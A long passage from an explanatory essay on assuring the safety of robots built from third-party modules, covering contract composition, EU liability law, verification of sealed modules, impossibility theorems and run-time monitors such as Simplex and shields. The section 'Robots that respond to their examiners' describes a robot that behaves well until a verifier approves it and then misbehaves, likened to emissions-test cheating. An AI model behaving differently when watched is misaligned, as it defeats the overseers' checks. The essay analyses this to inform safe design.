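Robert had never held anyone, so Selfd's developers might not have thought to write the assumption about detained people. Their contract would then assume only that the pressure sensors work. Deta's guarantee doesn't contradict that, so the check would pass, and Robert would strike the first detainee who struggled.

The false premise here is that selfd satisfies its contract; the rules for combining contracts have not failed. When the sensors work, the contract forbids Robert from striking someone who is only struggling to get free, but in some runs Robert does so. The developers thought selfd satisfied its contract because they had never tested it on anyone Robert was holding.

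A model checker could find the mistake by checking selfd in every situation that its written assumption allows, if the model included pressure from someone in Robert's arms. But the developers who forgot to write the assumption would probably also leave this pressure out of the model, and the proof would then succeed. The quotient has the same limitation because it can include only the assumptions that the neighbouring modules' developers wrote down.

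Engineers can catch some unwritten assumptions by specifying the software structure they expect the robot to have. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) defines a structural contract as two sets of facts about nodes, settings and connections. One set contains the required facts, and a larger set contains all the permitted ones. If the household robot's contract had allowed only the walking module to publish to the topic "head", the fetching module's connection to that topic would have been outside the permitted set. The engineers would then have received a warning even if nobody had written down that the camera must face forward.

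This would not help with Robert. Deta affects selfd by pressing a person against the sensors, and the list of connections between nodes doesn't include that person. Qin and colleagues' checker also works from published interfaces, so it can't find an assumption that isn't in any of them. Checking contracts while the robot runs can reveal some of these failures, though perhaps only after the first blow.

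### Who answers for the combined robot

The main international standard on this subject is the ISO 22166 series on modularity for service robots. Part 1, from 2021, sets requirements for designing and integrating modules, and is addressed to both module makers and the integrators who choose modules for a robot. Part 201, from 2024, defines a common format for describing modules. Engineers could use such a format to record assumptions, which today's skill stores mostly have no place for. For safety, Part 1 only gives guidance on applying existing safety standards to modules. It is not itself a safety standard, so following it does not show that a combination of modules is safe.

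In the European Union, the main relevant law is the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The original date was 14 January, but the EU later corrected it, according to IBF Solutions' list of changes. A Northern Ireland Assembly notice on a 2026 amendment still gives 20 January. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), machines placed on the EU market before that date must comply with the old directive.

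Under the Regulation, a change to a machine that is already on the market or in use is a *substantial modification* if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

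A substantial modification may be physical or digital, so installing a module can count as one. Whoever carries it out takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine, including assessing its risks, following the required conformity procedure and declaring that it meets the Regulation. Private owners who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

| Installation | Who has the manufacturer's duties |
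|---|---|
| The robot maker's store installs a skill that the maker planned for | The robot maker |
| A hospital installs a lifting module that the maker did not foresee, and the robot needs new protective devices | The hospital, or the firm that made the change for it |
| A private owner installs the same module at home | The robot maker, for the robot as sold; nobody, for the change |
| A business installs an unforeseen module that creates a hazard but needs no further protection of the kinds listed | The robot maker, for the robot as sold; nobody, for the change |

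The last two rows leave a gap for robots with downloadable skills. On the household robot, the fetching module created a new hazard by turning the camera away from the doorway. The remedy might be a single line of code that slows the robot whenever its head is turned. It is debatable whether that line counts as a protective device that requires changes to the safety control system. If it doesn't, even a cleaning firm that installed the module would not become the manufacturer.

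The module's developer may have separate duties, because the Regulation covers safety components, including software, that a firm sells separately to perform a safety function. A module that stops the robot near people would probably qualify, but one that adds a dance routine would not. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under it, the maker of a defective module can be liable for damages alongside the maker of the robot that contains it.

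EUROGIP explains that a vision system that uses machine learning to detect people could fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. A 2026 amendment resolved this overlap by moving machinery to another section of an annex to the AI Act, so rules for AI in machines will come mainly through machinery law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* calls this a sectoral approach.

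Machine makers have also objected to parts of the Regulation. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* cited concern that aligning safety requirements with other new laws could lead to differing interpretations. The cybersecurity provisions matter for modules because they require protection of safety software against corruption. The Regulation also requires a record of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale, kept for five years after each upload.

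Such a record would help investigators find out which modules Robert was running, but not whether its maker had foreseen the combination. Contracts could help with that. If a maker published the assumptions and guarantees that every added module must respect, a module that satisfied them would be easier to treat as a planned change, which the maker is responsible for. If a module didn't satisfy them, the installer would have warning that adding it might make them the manufacturer. The Regulation doesn't require makers to publish such contracts, and a maker that wants to limit its responsibility has a reason to keep its list of planned changes short.

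## Evidence about modules whose insides are hidden

Suppose a hospital buys a self-defence module as a sealed package. The supplier states that the module never pushes anyone who is not attacking. The hospital's engineers copy this statement into the module's contract and use it to prove that the whole robot never pushes a bystander. If the statement is false, the robot can push bystanders even though the proof contains no mistake.

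The engineers therefore need evidence that the module matches its description. How much they can get depends largely on what the supplier will reveal.

| Method | What the supplier reveals | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | The machine code and a proof | The code has the stated property in every run |
| Black-box checking | An upper limit on the number of internal states | The module has the property in every run, if the limit is correct |
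| Statistical testing | Nothing, though the buyer must be able to run the module | The failure rate is probably below some figure, in conditions like those of the test |
| Neural-network verification | The network's structure and parameters | The network has the property for every input in a stated range |

### A proof in the package

The computer scientist George Necula developed *proof-carrying code* in the 1990s for programs from suppliers whom the buyer has no reason to trust. It works in four steps:

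1. The buyer publishes a policy, such as "the commanded hand speed never exceeds 0.25 metres per second".
2. A program reads the supplier's machine code and produces a formula that, if true, guarantees that the code follows the policy.
3. The supplier finds a proof of the formula and ships it with the code.
4. The buyer's own software generates the formula again, checks every step of the proof, and installs the module only if all of them are valid.

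Suppose the arm module ends with the instructions "if v is above 0.25, set v to 0.25; then send v to the motor". The formula has one part for each case:

for every v: (v > 0.25 ⇒ 0.25 ≤ 0.25) and (v ≤ 0.25 ⇒ v ≤ 0.25)

Both parts are obviously true, so the proof is short. If someone deletes the first instruction after the supplier ships the module, the formula becomes "for every v: v ≤ 0.25". That is false, so the old proof doesn't prove it and the buyer's checker rejects the package. If a different change leaves the proof valid, the changed code still follows the policy.

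Finding a proof can take months of skilled work, but checking one is quick and mechanical. Necula and Peter Lee tried the method in 1996 on packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic inside an operating system's kernel. Each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check, and the filters then ran without further safety checks. The buyer does not have to trust the supplier, but still has to trust the software that generates the formula, the proof checker and the model of the processor.

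The supplier can keep the source code secret but has to hand over the machine code, which a competitor could study. A more serious limit is that the policy can refer only to values the code computes, such as the arm's speed. Whether someone is attacking is one of those values only if the module has a variable for it, and even then the supplier can prove only that the module never pushes while that variable is false. This proof is useful because it rules out a push through some forgotten branch of the code, but it gives the hospital no evidence that the variable is false when two nurses are play-fighting.

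### Learning a model from outside

If the supplier keeps the machine code secret as well, the buyer can only send inputs to the module and record its outputs. *Black Box Checking* (1999), by Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis, shows how to combine this kind of testing with model checking.

The checking program resets the module, sends it a sequence of inputs and records the response, then repeats this with other sequences. If two sequences lead to different responses to the same later inputs, they must have left the module in different internal states. The program uses these differences to build a model of the module's states and the inputs that lead from one to another. A model checker then searches the model for a violation of the property. If it finds one, the program tries the inputs that produced it on the real module. If the module also violates the property, the buyer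 has found a fault; otherwise, the program corrects the model.

If the model contains no violation, the program must still check that the model matches the module, which requires an upper limit on the number of states the module could have. Suppose a gripper module accepts ten different inputs and drops its load only after one particular sequence of eight. The module needs nine states, one for each number of correct inputs so far, from zero to eight. Until the program tries that sequence, the module responds as if it had a single state. There are 100 million sequences of eight inputs, and trying them all at one per second would take about three years.

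If the supplier had claimed that the module has at most five states, the program would have stopped after much shorter sequences and approved the gripper. With ten inputs, each extra state the limit allows multiplies the number of sequences by about ten, so a buyer who sets a high limit to be safe may never finish testing. The buyer also cannot determine the limit from outside, because a larger module could give the same responses to every test and a different response to the next input. The method therefore depends on a fact about the inside of the module that the buyer has to get from the supplier.

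The method described here also assumes that the module can be reset, that it always responds in the same way to the same sequence of inputs, and that it has a manageable number of possible inputs. A self-defence module that reads a camera has far too many. The number of possible 640-by-480-pixel images with 256 levels of grey has about 740,000 digits. Engineers could group the images into a few classes, such as "person near" and "nobody near", but the module may respond differently to two images in the same class, so its responses to a sequence of classes would no longer be consistent. Black-box checking therefore suits parts like arbiters and grippers, which receive only a few kinds of command.

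### The 2,995 trials

Statistical testing needs no information about the inside of a module. Suppose the module fails with probability *p* in each encounter with a bystander. The probability that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the hospital needs enough trials that a module with that rate would get through all of them at most 5% of the time:

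0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The smallest whole number is 2,995. A module with a higher failure rate would pass even less often.

The 95% is the chance that the test rejects a module that fails once in 1,000 encounters, not the chance that a module that passes is good. If a hospital tested 100 modules that all failed at that rate, about five would pass, and all five would be bad.

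Ruling out a small failure rate *p* takes about 3/*p* trials. At one minute per staged encounter, 2,995 trials take about 50 hours. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials, or almost six years without a break. A test that allows one failure needs 4,742 trials to give the same assurance as the 2,995-trial test. The hospital must choose that test in advance, because adding trials after a disappointing result weakens the guarantee.

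Independent trials are hard to arrange. Suppose the hospital hires 30 actors and has each walk past the robot 100 times. If the module's mistakes depend on a person's build or clothing, the 100 walks by one actor count as little more than one trial. In the worst case, the 3,000 walks amount to 30 independent trials, which rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%.

The trials also have to resemble the robot's later work, and installing another module can change that work. Suppose the self-defence module never pushes a bystander who is standing free, but misjudges 5% of the people the robot is holding. The robot cannot hold anyone during the test, so the module passes all 2,995 trials. The hospital then installs a lifting module, and the robot is now holding the other person in a fifth of its encounters. The failure rate becomes 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 100, which is ten times the rate the test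 had ruled out.

An engineer who knows only that 1% of encounters are of a new kind has to allow for failure in all of those new encounters. Even if the other encounters haven't changed, the old sample then supports only an upper bound of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 1.1%, on the failure rate. The hospital could keep the old trials and add new ones with people in the robot's arms, but it would have to know which encounters the lifting module changes. That is hard to know because a module can affect other encounters in ways that nobody has listed, such as through the weight of a crate.

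### Networks with known parameters

A buyer who has a neural network's parameters can use verification tools to calculate which outputs are possible for a whole range of inputs.

Most of these tools were first designed for networks of *ReLU* neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, if the sum is 2a − b, where *a* lies between 0 and 1 and *b* between 0.5 and 1, then the sum lies between −1 and 1.5 and the output between 0 and 1.5. The tool uses such limits to calculate those of the next layer, and so on to the end of the network. The limits get looser with every layer, because the tool allows for combinations of values that never occur together. If they become too loose to prove the property, the tool splits the problem into two cases, one in which a certain neuron's sum is positive and one in which it isn't. With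 300 neurons there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, so a tool succeeds only if it can settle most of them in large groups.

Guy Katz and colleagues used a related method in 2017 on networks designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 parameters. One property limited the score a network could give to the advice "no conflict" if an intruding aircraft was distant and much slower than the aircraft being advised. The networks had only five inputs, such as distance and speed, so engineers could write down exactly which situations the property covered.

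By 2025, researchers were applying the tools to much larger networks. The benchmarks for VNN-COMP 2025, the field's yearly competition, still included the collision-avoidance networks, but they also included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The property for the classifier is much weaker, requiring only that small changes to the pixels of a given photograph do not change the label. Another benchmark is a vision transformer, a network of the general type that robot policies use, with fewer than 100,000 parameters.

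Lujie Yang, Hongkai Dai and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to control a pendulum and a flying robot confined to a vertical plane, then proved that each machine returns to its target from anywhere in a certain region. A guarantee about movement is closer to what a hospital needs than a guarantee that a label stays stable. But the proof requires equations for how the machine moves, and nobody has such equations for a frightened patient.

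OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model published in 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, which is about 50 times as many as the classifier and 500,000 times as many as one of the collision-avoidance networks. Physical Intelligence's π0, from the same year, has about 3 billion. Even if faster tools could handle models this large, the hospital would still need to define a property to verify. The property "the label stays the same near this photograph" is easy to define but covers only one photograph, whereas "the robot never pushes someone who is not attacking" covers every image of every person the robot may meet, and no one can list those images or define them by a formula. Trials are currently the more realistic source of evidence for a large policy.

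### Why no checker works for every robot

Better tools will not produce a checker that is always right. In 1953, Henry Rice published a proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given *non-trivial semantic property*. A semantic property concerns what a program does, regardless of how its author wrote it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

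The computer scientists Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann have extended the result to robots. They needed a separate argument because Rice's theorem is about programs that take an input, calculate and stop, while a robot's program keeps reading its sensors and responding, perhaps for ever. In their model, the robot repeats a cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and every cycle finishes within a fixed time. The robot can spread a long calculation over many cycles, so this time limit does not make it predictable.

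*Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) describes a type of robot for which no algorithm can determine, in every case, whether the robot will always obey the rules. The robot starts with a program that always obeys them. In each cycle, it also carries out 100 steps of an unrelated calculation, and if the calculation ever ends, the robot starts breaking the rules. It therefore obeys the rules forever if and only if the calculation never ends. An algorithm that could judge every such robot could also determine whether any given calculation ends, which Turing proved to be impossible.

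For example, a linen robot might use its spare time to search for a counterexample to an unsettled mathematical conjecture and, if it finds one, push the first person it meets. To certify this robot, the hospital's engineers would have to settle the conjecture. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann mention an earlier paper by Englert and colleagues that describes a similar robot. Whether that robot acts rightly depends on whether another agent's program ever halts.

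The calculation may need more and more memory, so the argument assumes that the robot's memory has no limit. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, also allow a robot that passes the calculation to a computer in the cloud and waits for the result. Their version covers every non-trivial property that is *regular*, which means that it meets two conditions:

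- If a run violates the property, it still does so after the robot has first stood idle for a while.
- If a run in which the robot only stands idle violates the property, it still does so after any earlier activity.

The requirement "the robot never pushes a bystander" is regular, because a push violates it even if the robot waits first. "The robot delivers the linen at least once" is not regular, because a robot satisfies it by delivering the linen and then standing idle forever.

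Wiedermann and van Leeuwen think it is easy to see that ethical behaviour is regular. This is doubtful for duties that a robot can discharge. Standing idle beside a fallen patient is wrong, but it may be right if the robot has just called a nurse, so whether an act is ethical can depend on what the robot did earlier. The 2021 construction avoids this problem because its robot can switch to an act that no earlier activity excuses, such as hitting the patient. The conclusion therefore still holds for any code of ethics that forbids such an act.

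### Robots that respond to their examiners

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen consider a verifier that has the robot's complete program and can also watch the robot. The verifier chooses the situations the robot faces and can observe it for any length of time before giving a verdict. It may use any deterministic method, even one that no computer could carry out. The robot can also follow the verifier's progress.

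Suppose a robot is programmed to behave well until a verifier approves it and to misbehave afterwards. If the verifier approves the robot, the robot misbehaves, so the approval was wrong. The proof assumes that a verifier that rejects a robot in one session will reject it in every session. A rejected robot therefore never gets the approval that would trigger its misbehaviour, and it always behaves well, so rejecting it was also wrong.

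Volkswagen sold diesel cars that worked on a related principle. Their software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and fully controlled emissions only under those conditions. Hiding the verdict from a robot would block the exact argument, but probably wouldn't help much, since a robot working on a ward can infer that somebody has approved it.

The main theorem of the 2021 report is about judging a single message at the moment one robot sends it to another. Suppose it is right for the second robot to go left and wrong for it to go right. The first robot can tell it to do either, and a checking module has to determine whether the message will be ethical. Before sending anything, the first robot runs the same module on itself. If the module outputs "ethical", the robot sends "go right", and if it outputs "unethical", the robot sends "go left", so the module is wrong in both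 cases. To run the module on itself, the first robot needs a copy of its own program, which it gets from the second robot, a machine of the same type.

This argument doesn't use Turing's result and doesn't need unlimited memory. It relies on other assumptions:

- The robot can consult the checking module or run a copy of it.
- The robot can read the other robot's program and current state.
- Both messages are always available, and one is acceptable while the other isn't.
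- The module always answers yes or no, and never "I don't know".

The first assumption is the easiest for a hospital to make false. The hospital can keep the checker on a computer that the robot cannot reach, though a supplier who obtains a copy could build it into the robot. The result for robots with limited memory would also not apply to a checker too large for the robot to run, because Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann prove it only for checkers that fit on a robot.

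### Ways round the results

All these theorems are about a checker that gives the right verdict on every robot. A hospital can use a weaker checker, because approving a dangerous robot may get someone hurt, while rejecting a harmless one means the hospital has to buy another. For example, a verifier might read the program of a robot that behaves well until someone approves it, and reject the robot. That verdict is wrong according to the theorem, but the hospital has lost nothing it should want. The theorems don't rule out a checker that may answer "I don't know" but whose "yes" is always correct.

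Proof-carrying code is such a checker. The buyer's software accepts a module only if it comes with a valid proof, so it never has to search for one. However, some harmless modules cannot pass. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that for a non-trivial regular property, no program could list all the robots that have it, even with unlimited time. If every compliant robot had a proof that software could check, a program could produce exactly that list by checking all possible proofs in order of length. So any proof system the hospital chooses will leave some compliant robots without a proof. These robots are probably mostly contrived, like the robot with the conjecture, and a supplier of linen software can leave the conjecture out.

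Another way is to restrict the language in which suppliers write modules. The Linux kernel does this for small programs called eBPF programs. Before one runs, a verifier checks the paths the program could take and rejects it unless the verifier can show that the program ends and stays within its permitted memory. The verifier therefore also rejects some harmless programs. The 2022 report confirms that an algorithm can always decide whether a robot keeps to its rules if the robot's behaviour and the rules can both be described with finitely many states.

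Every real robot has a finite number of states, because its memory is finite. But a single gigabyte can hold about 2 to the power of 8 billion different contents, so the algorithm would be useless without a much smaller model. It helps the hospital only if the supplier designs the module to have few states.

Limiting the time also helps in theory. "The robot pushes no bystander in its first hour" is not regular, because a robot can escape the requirement by standing idle until the hour is over. In the Utrecht model, an algorithm can decide it by trying every sequence of sensor readings, since every cycle ends on time and the sensors have finitely many possible readings. But at ten cycles a second, an hour has 36,000 cycles, so even with a single yes-or-no sensor, the number of sequences has more than 10,000 digits. Model checkers can treat many sequences at once, which makes it feasible to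 check simple modules over short periods.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest limiting the programs or avoiding the need to know non-trivial properties. To avoid that need, they recommend ethical rules that leave no room for differing opinions, such as always preferring the passengers' survival. This seems to be a mistake. A clear rule settles which act is right, but a robot can still break it. Compliance therefore remains a non-trivial property, because some robots comply and others do not. Their 2022 report gives obeying the traffic rules as an example of a non-trivial property, and traffic rules are fairly clear.

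That report's results rule out a governor that predicts whether a given robot will always behave ethically. The report claims that they also rule out ethical governors like Arkin's, but Arkin's governor has an easier task, because it judges one proposed action at a time and needs no knowledge of the rest of the program. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that designers should use *correctness by construction*, which means developing the program and the proof together. The theorems allow this, because a designer has to prove something about only one robot and can choose one that makes the proof easy.

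### The claim that internals need not be known

Bringsjord and colleagues claim that one can reason about a module regardless of what is inside it. This holds once someone has a true description of the module, but getting that description is a separate problem.

Even with a correct translation of the module's code into logic, an engineer would still have to prove from it that the module never pushes a bystander, and by Rice's theorem no method can settle such questions for every program. A short list of duties and desires like Robert's is easier to use, but someone who can't see inside the module can't confirm that the list is accurate.

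When a sealed module comes without code, a proof or a limit on its states, the hospital can judge it only by trials. After 2,995 trials without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 in encounters like those it staged. The knowledge base cannot store a failure rate, so an engineer would probably enter "never pushes a bystander", which would then count as certain in every later proof. If the true rate is just under 1 in 1,000 and the robot has 20 such encounters a day, it will push a bystander about seven times a year.

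## Limiting modules while the robot runs

If seven pushes a year are too many, more trials won't reduce the number, because trials only measure the failure rate. The hospital's engineers can instead stop the self-defence module from controlling the motors directly. The module then sends its commands to a small program that the engineers have verified, and the robot carries out only the commands this program allows. The program is a *run-time monitor*, software that watches a running system and reports or stops violations of a stated property. The engineers don't have to prove anything about the module, which may be a large neural network.

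The monitor has to enforce a property that a small program can check, such as "Never touch anyone with more than a set amount of energy." "Never push anyone who is not attacking" is unsuitable because the monitor would have to recognise an attack, which is the hardest part of the module's own job. With the energy limit, the robot may still push the wrong person, but it can't push hard enough to injure anyone.

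### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have used this idea since the 1990s in a design called the *Simplex architecture*, which has three parts:

- an untrusted controller, which does the job well but which nobody has proved safe
- a fallback controller, which is simpler, usually slower, and verified
- a decision module, also verified, which switches between them

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

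The decision module must switch to the fallback while the robot's state is still recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system within its limits from that state onward. A robot that is 10 centimetres from a wall and needs 25 centimetres to stop has not broken any limit yet, but its state is not recoverable.

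In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) designed such a system for a delivery robot. The pavement is 2 metres wide, so the robot must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The untrusted controller is a neural network trained on recorded drives. The fallback steers towards a point on the path 1 metre ahead and keeps the robot's speed to at most half a metre per second.

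To find the recoverable states, the researchers simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, about 1.19 million runs. They drew the boundary to exclude the states from which the robot did not settle on the path. Inside the boundary, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path under the fallback. The robot can travel 5 centimetres between decisions, so they tightened the boundary to 0.631 metres so that the switch to the fallback happens one step early.

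Switching back from the fallback also requires a rule, because two controllers that are each stable can make a robot unstable if they alternate quickly. The fallback therefore keeps control for 12.45 seconds, the longest it took to return the robot to its path in the simulations.

The researchers then simulated a course with square corners. A network whose training they had deliberately cut short strayed up to 2.75 metres from the path by itself and up to 0.94 metres with Simplex. For the fully trained network, the figures were 1.38 and 0.71 metres. With that network, Simplex also reduced the robot's average speed from 0.73 to 0.49 metres per second, the same as with the fallback alone.

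The 0.94 metres is within the limit but well above the 0.681 metres that was supposed to be the worst case. Jäger and colleagues explain that the sharp corners created situations their analysis had not covered. The 1.19 million simulated runs are only a sample of the possible runs, so this fallback is well tested but not proved safe. The researchers also drove a real robot with the poorly trained network and Simplex, but published only a video.

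### What the engineers must prove

The guarantee depends on the monitor receiving every command and switching to the fallback in time, and on the fallback being safe from every state in which the monitor can invoke it.

The first claim fails if any module can reach the motors by another route. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, including some deep in the system. Similarly, a module might move a robot's hand by publishing to a topic, changing a stored speed setting or calling the motor's own software. The module must also be unable to alter the monitor.

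The monitor has to keep running as well. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex keeps a machine safe only if the decision module and the fallback run in every control cycle, so the protection can end if the operating system they share with other software crashes. To avoid this, *S3A* (2012) puts both on a separate chip.

The second claim is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a robot moves towards a person at speed *v*, the brakes take effect after a delay *t*, and they slow the robot at a rate *a*. The distance it needs is

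v·t + v² / (2a)

At 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot travels 0.2 metres before the brakes take effect and 0.25 metres while braking. The switch must therefore happen at least 0.45 metres from the person. If it happens at 0.3 metres, the robot hits the person at about 0.77 metres per second.

This assumes the person stands still. Stopping takes 0.7 seconds in all, so if the person is walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the switch must happen when the person is 1.15 metres away.

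Other modules can also change the robot's stopping distance. Suppose the hospital installs a fetching module, and the robot carries a heavy crate that halves its braking to 1 metre per second squared. The robot now needs 0.7 metres to stop in front of a person who is standing still. If the monitor still switches at 0.45 metres, the robot hits the person at about 0.7 metres per second, even though the monitor's code has not changed and its proof was correct for the robot without the crate.

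A monitor that waits for stronger evidence raises fewer false alarms but responds later. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes one that accumulates evidence over many steps before it locks a robot arm's brakes. The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs. But under some faults, such as a 25-newton force in a drawer task, the arm left its safe region within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

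The third claim is hardest to prove for robots that cannot simply stop. A walking humanoid that freezes may fall on someone. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) presents a monitor that predicts falls. Under the hardest simulated pushes, the torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident warning. If switching to the fallback takes 0.2 seconds, the fallback has an average of 0.38 seconds left to soften the fall. A proof would need to use the shortest warning time rather than the average.

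Some fallbacks are simple enough to analyse in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) mentions Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. For more complicated fallbacks, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace proof in advance. The fallback can then be a neural network too, as long as the checking program is correct.

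### Shields for learned policies

A *shield*, or safety filter, checks each command separately instead of handing control to a fallback for several seconds. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a shield that passes safe commands unchanged. If a command is unsafe, the shield searches for a safe one close to it, and uses a fallback if it finds none.

Many shields use a *barrier function*, a number *h* that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the edge of safety. The shield allows a command only if

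(rate of change of h) + α·h ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. Suppose *h* is the distance in metres between a robot's hand and a glass, and α is 10. At a distance of 2 centimetres, the hand may approach the glass at up to 0.2 metres per second, at 1 centimetre up to 0.1, and at zero not at all. If the policy commands 0.3 metres per second towards the glass and 0.1 sideways, the shield reduces the approach to 0.2 and leaves the sideways movement alone, because it selects the permitted command closest to the proposed one.

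In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) applied this rule to five egg-shaped zones around a robot arm's gripper, wrist and forearm. A vision-language model identifies the object to avoid, and cameras locate and track it. A vision-language-action model proposes the movements, and the shield leaves that model unchanged.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, built a shield that only slows the arm along the path the policy intended:

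1. The policy outputs its next few movements, and the shield turns them into a smooth path.
2. The shield calculates where the arm could be if it followed the path for one more step and then braked to a stop. It also calculates everywhere the person could be by then, given limits on how fast people move.
3. If the two cannot meet, or can meet only gently enough to be harmless, the arm takes the step and the shield stores the braking movement.
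4. Otherwise, the arm carries out the last braking movement that passed the check.

The arm therefore always has a verified way to stop, whatever the policy proposes next. Both groups tested their shields on physical arms:

| Task | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Completed without shield | Completed with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person (Römer and colleagues) | 67% of the time | 0% | 77% | 80% |
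| Taking blocks from a hand, two policies (Römer and colleagues) | 32% and 41% of the time | 0% | 100% and 77% | 97% and 80% |
| Putting a fork into a mouth (Römer and colleagues) | 85% of the time | 0% | 63% | 63% |
| Placing objects near a moving bottle or box (Agarwal and Raghunathan) | 11 of 16 runs | 3 of 16 runs | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

In the first three rows, a violation is a moment when the arm could have hit the person too hard, given how fast people can move, so a rate of 67% does not mean that the arm hit someone 67% of the time. The shield blocks exactly the states that count as violations, so the zeros show that the software works as proved, but not that people never move faster than the researchers assumed. Each figure comes from 30 runs, and the measured feeding runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth.

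Agarwal and Raghunathan counted actual contacts, and the fall from 11 to 3 is probably too large to be luck, though the difference in completed tasks could easily be. In simulation, the share of runs with a collision, defined as moving the object by more than a millimetre, fell from 66% to 27%. Better cameras would help only a little. In one simulated test, the arm hit the object in 22% of runs when the shield used camera images and in 18% when it had the object's exact shape and movement. The elbow and upper arm have no protective zone, which may explain some of these collisions.

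How a shield intervenes can affect the task more than how often it intervenes. Römer and colleagues also tried a barrier-function shield on the sorting task, and the arm completed only 43% of runs. The shield pushed the arm off its path into positions that had not occurred in the policy's training, and the policy often could not recover. Braking along the path avoids this, but an arm that can only brake will never get past an obstacle that doesn't move.

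*Turning Safety into Competence* proposes training the policy with its shield switched on, so that it learns to avoid being overruled. The policy and the shield are then matched to each other, which makes it harder to replace just one of them. A similar problem appears in *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026). A learned filter that adapted to the current policy raised the share of safe runs from 57.8% to 80.2%, but one that did not adapt lowered it to 18.2%. If a hospital updates a module and keeps the old learned filter, the filter may therefore make the robot more dangerous.

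Learned filters also need a margin for their own errors. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports trials with a wheeled delivery robot, in which the best planner without a filter succeeded in seven of ten. With a learned filter, the safety value occasionally dropped slightly below zero, but the robot didn't hit anything because the designers had treated every obstacle as larger than it was.

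### Monitors made from contracts

Engineers who have written contracts for their modules can turn those contracts into monitors. Cardoso and colleagues suggest this as future work for their inspection rover. If a module broke its contract, the monitor would alert the operator or trigger a corrective action.

ROSMonitoring generates monitors for robots that run ROS. As *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022) explains, the developer supplies a configuration file and the properties in a formal language. The tool then produces a monitor that checks the messages between nodes against those properties. The monitor examines only the current run, so it avoids the enormous searches that model checking can require. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) extends the tool to *services*, which are requests that one node sends directly to another, and to the order of messages on different topics.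 A monitor that read only topics would miss a command sent as a service request.

For the hospital robot's arm, the monitor would check that the load is at most 2 kilograms and that the hand moves no faster than 0.25 metres per second relative to the base. If the load reaches 6 kilograms, the arm's assumption has failed, and the engineers should look at the fetching module. If the hand moves too fast while the load is within its limit, the arm module has broken its guarantee.

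Other contracts are harder to monitor. The rover's detector should report every obstacle, but the monitor has no independent list of obstacles to compare with the detector's reports. A second sensor such as a bumper could reveal a missed obstacle, though only after the rover had hit it.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider worked out which properties a monitor can enforce if it observes a program's steps and stops the program just before a violation. Such a monitor must decide from what has happened so far, because the program might end before a later step makes the run acceptable. It also observes only one run, so it can't compare that run with others. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which rules out "the linen eventually arrives" and most secrecy requirements.

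The monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a breach happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. The linen robot's 20-minute deadline has the same problem, because a stopped robot can't deliver linen or alert a nurse.

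Momentum causes a similar difficulty. A monitor can block commands immediately, but the robot keeps moving for another 0.45 metres. The monitor also has no control over the person in front of the robot. Engineers therefore have to replace "the robot never touches anyone while moving" with a stricter rule about distance and speed that the monitor can enforce, and assume a limit on how fast people move.

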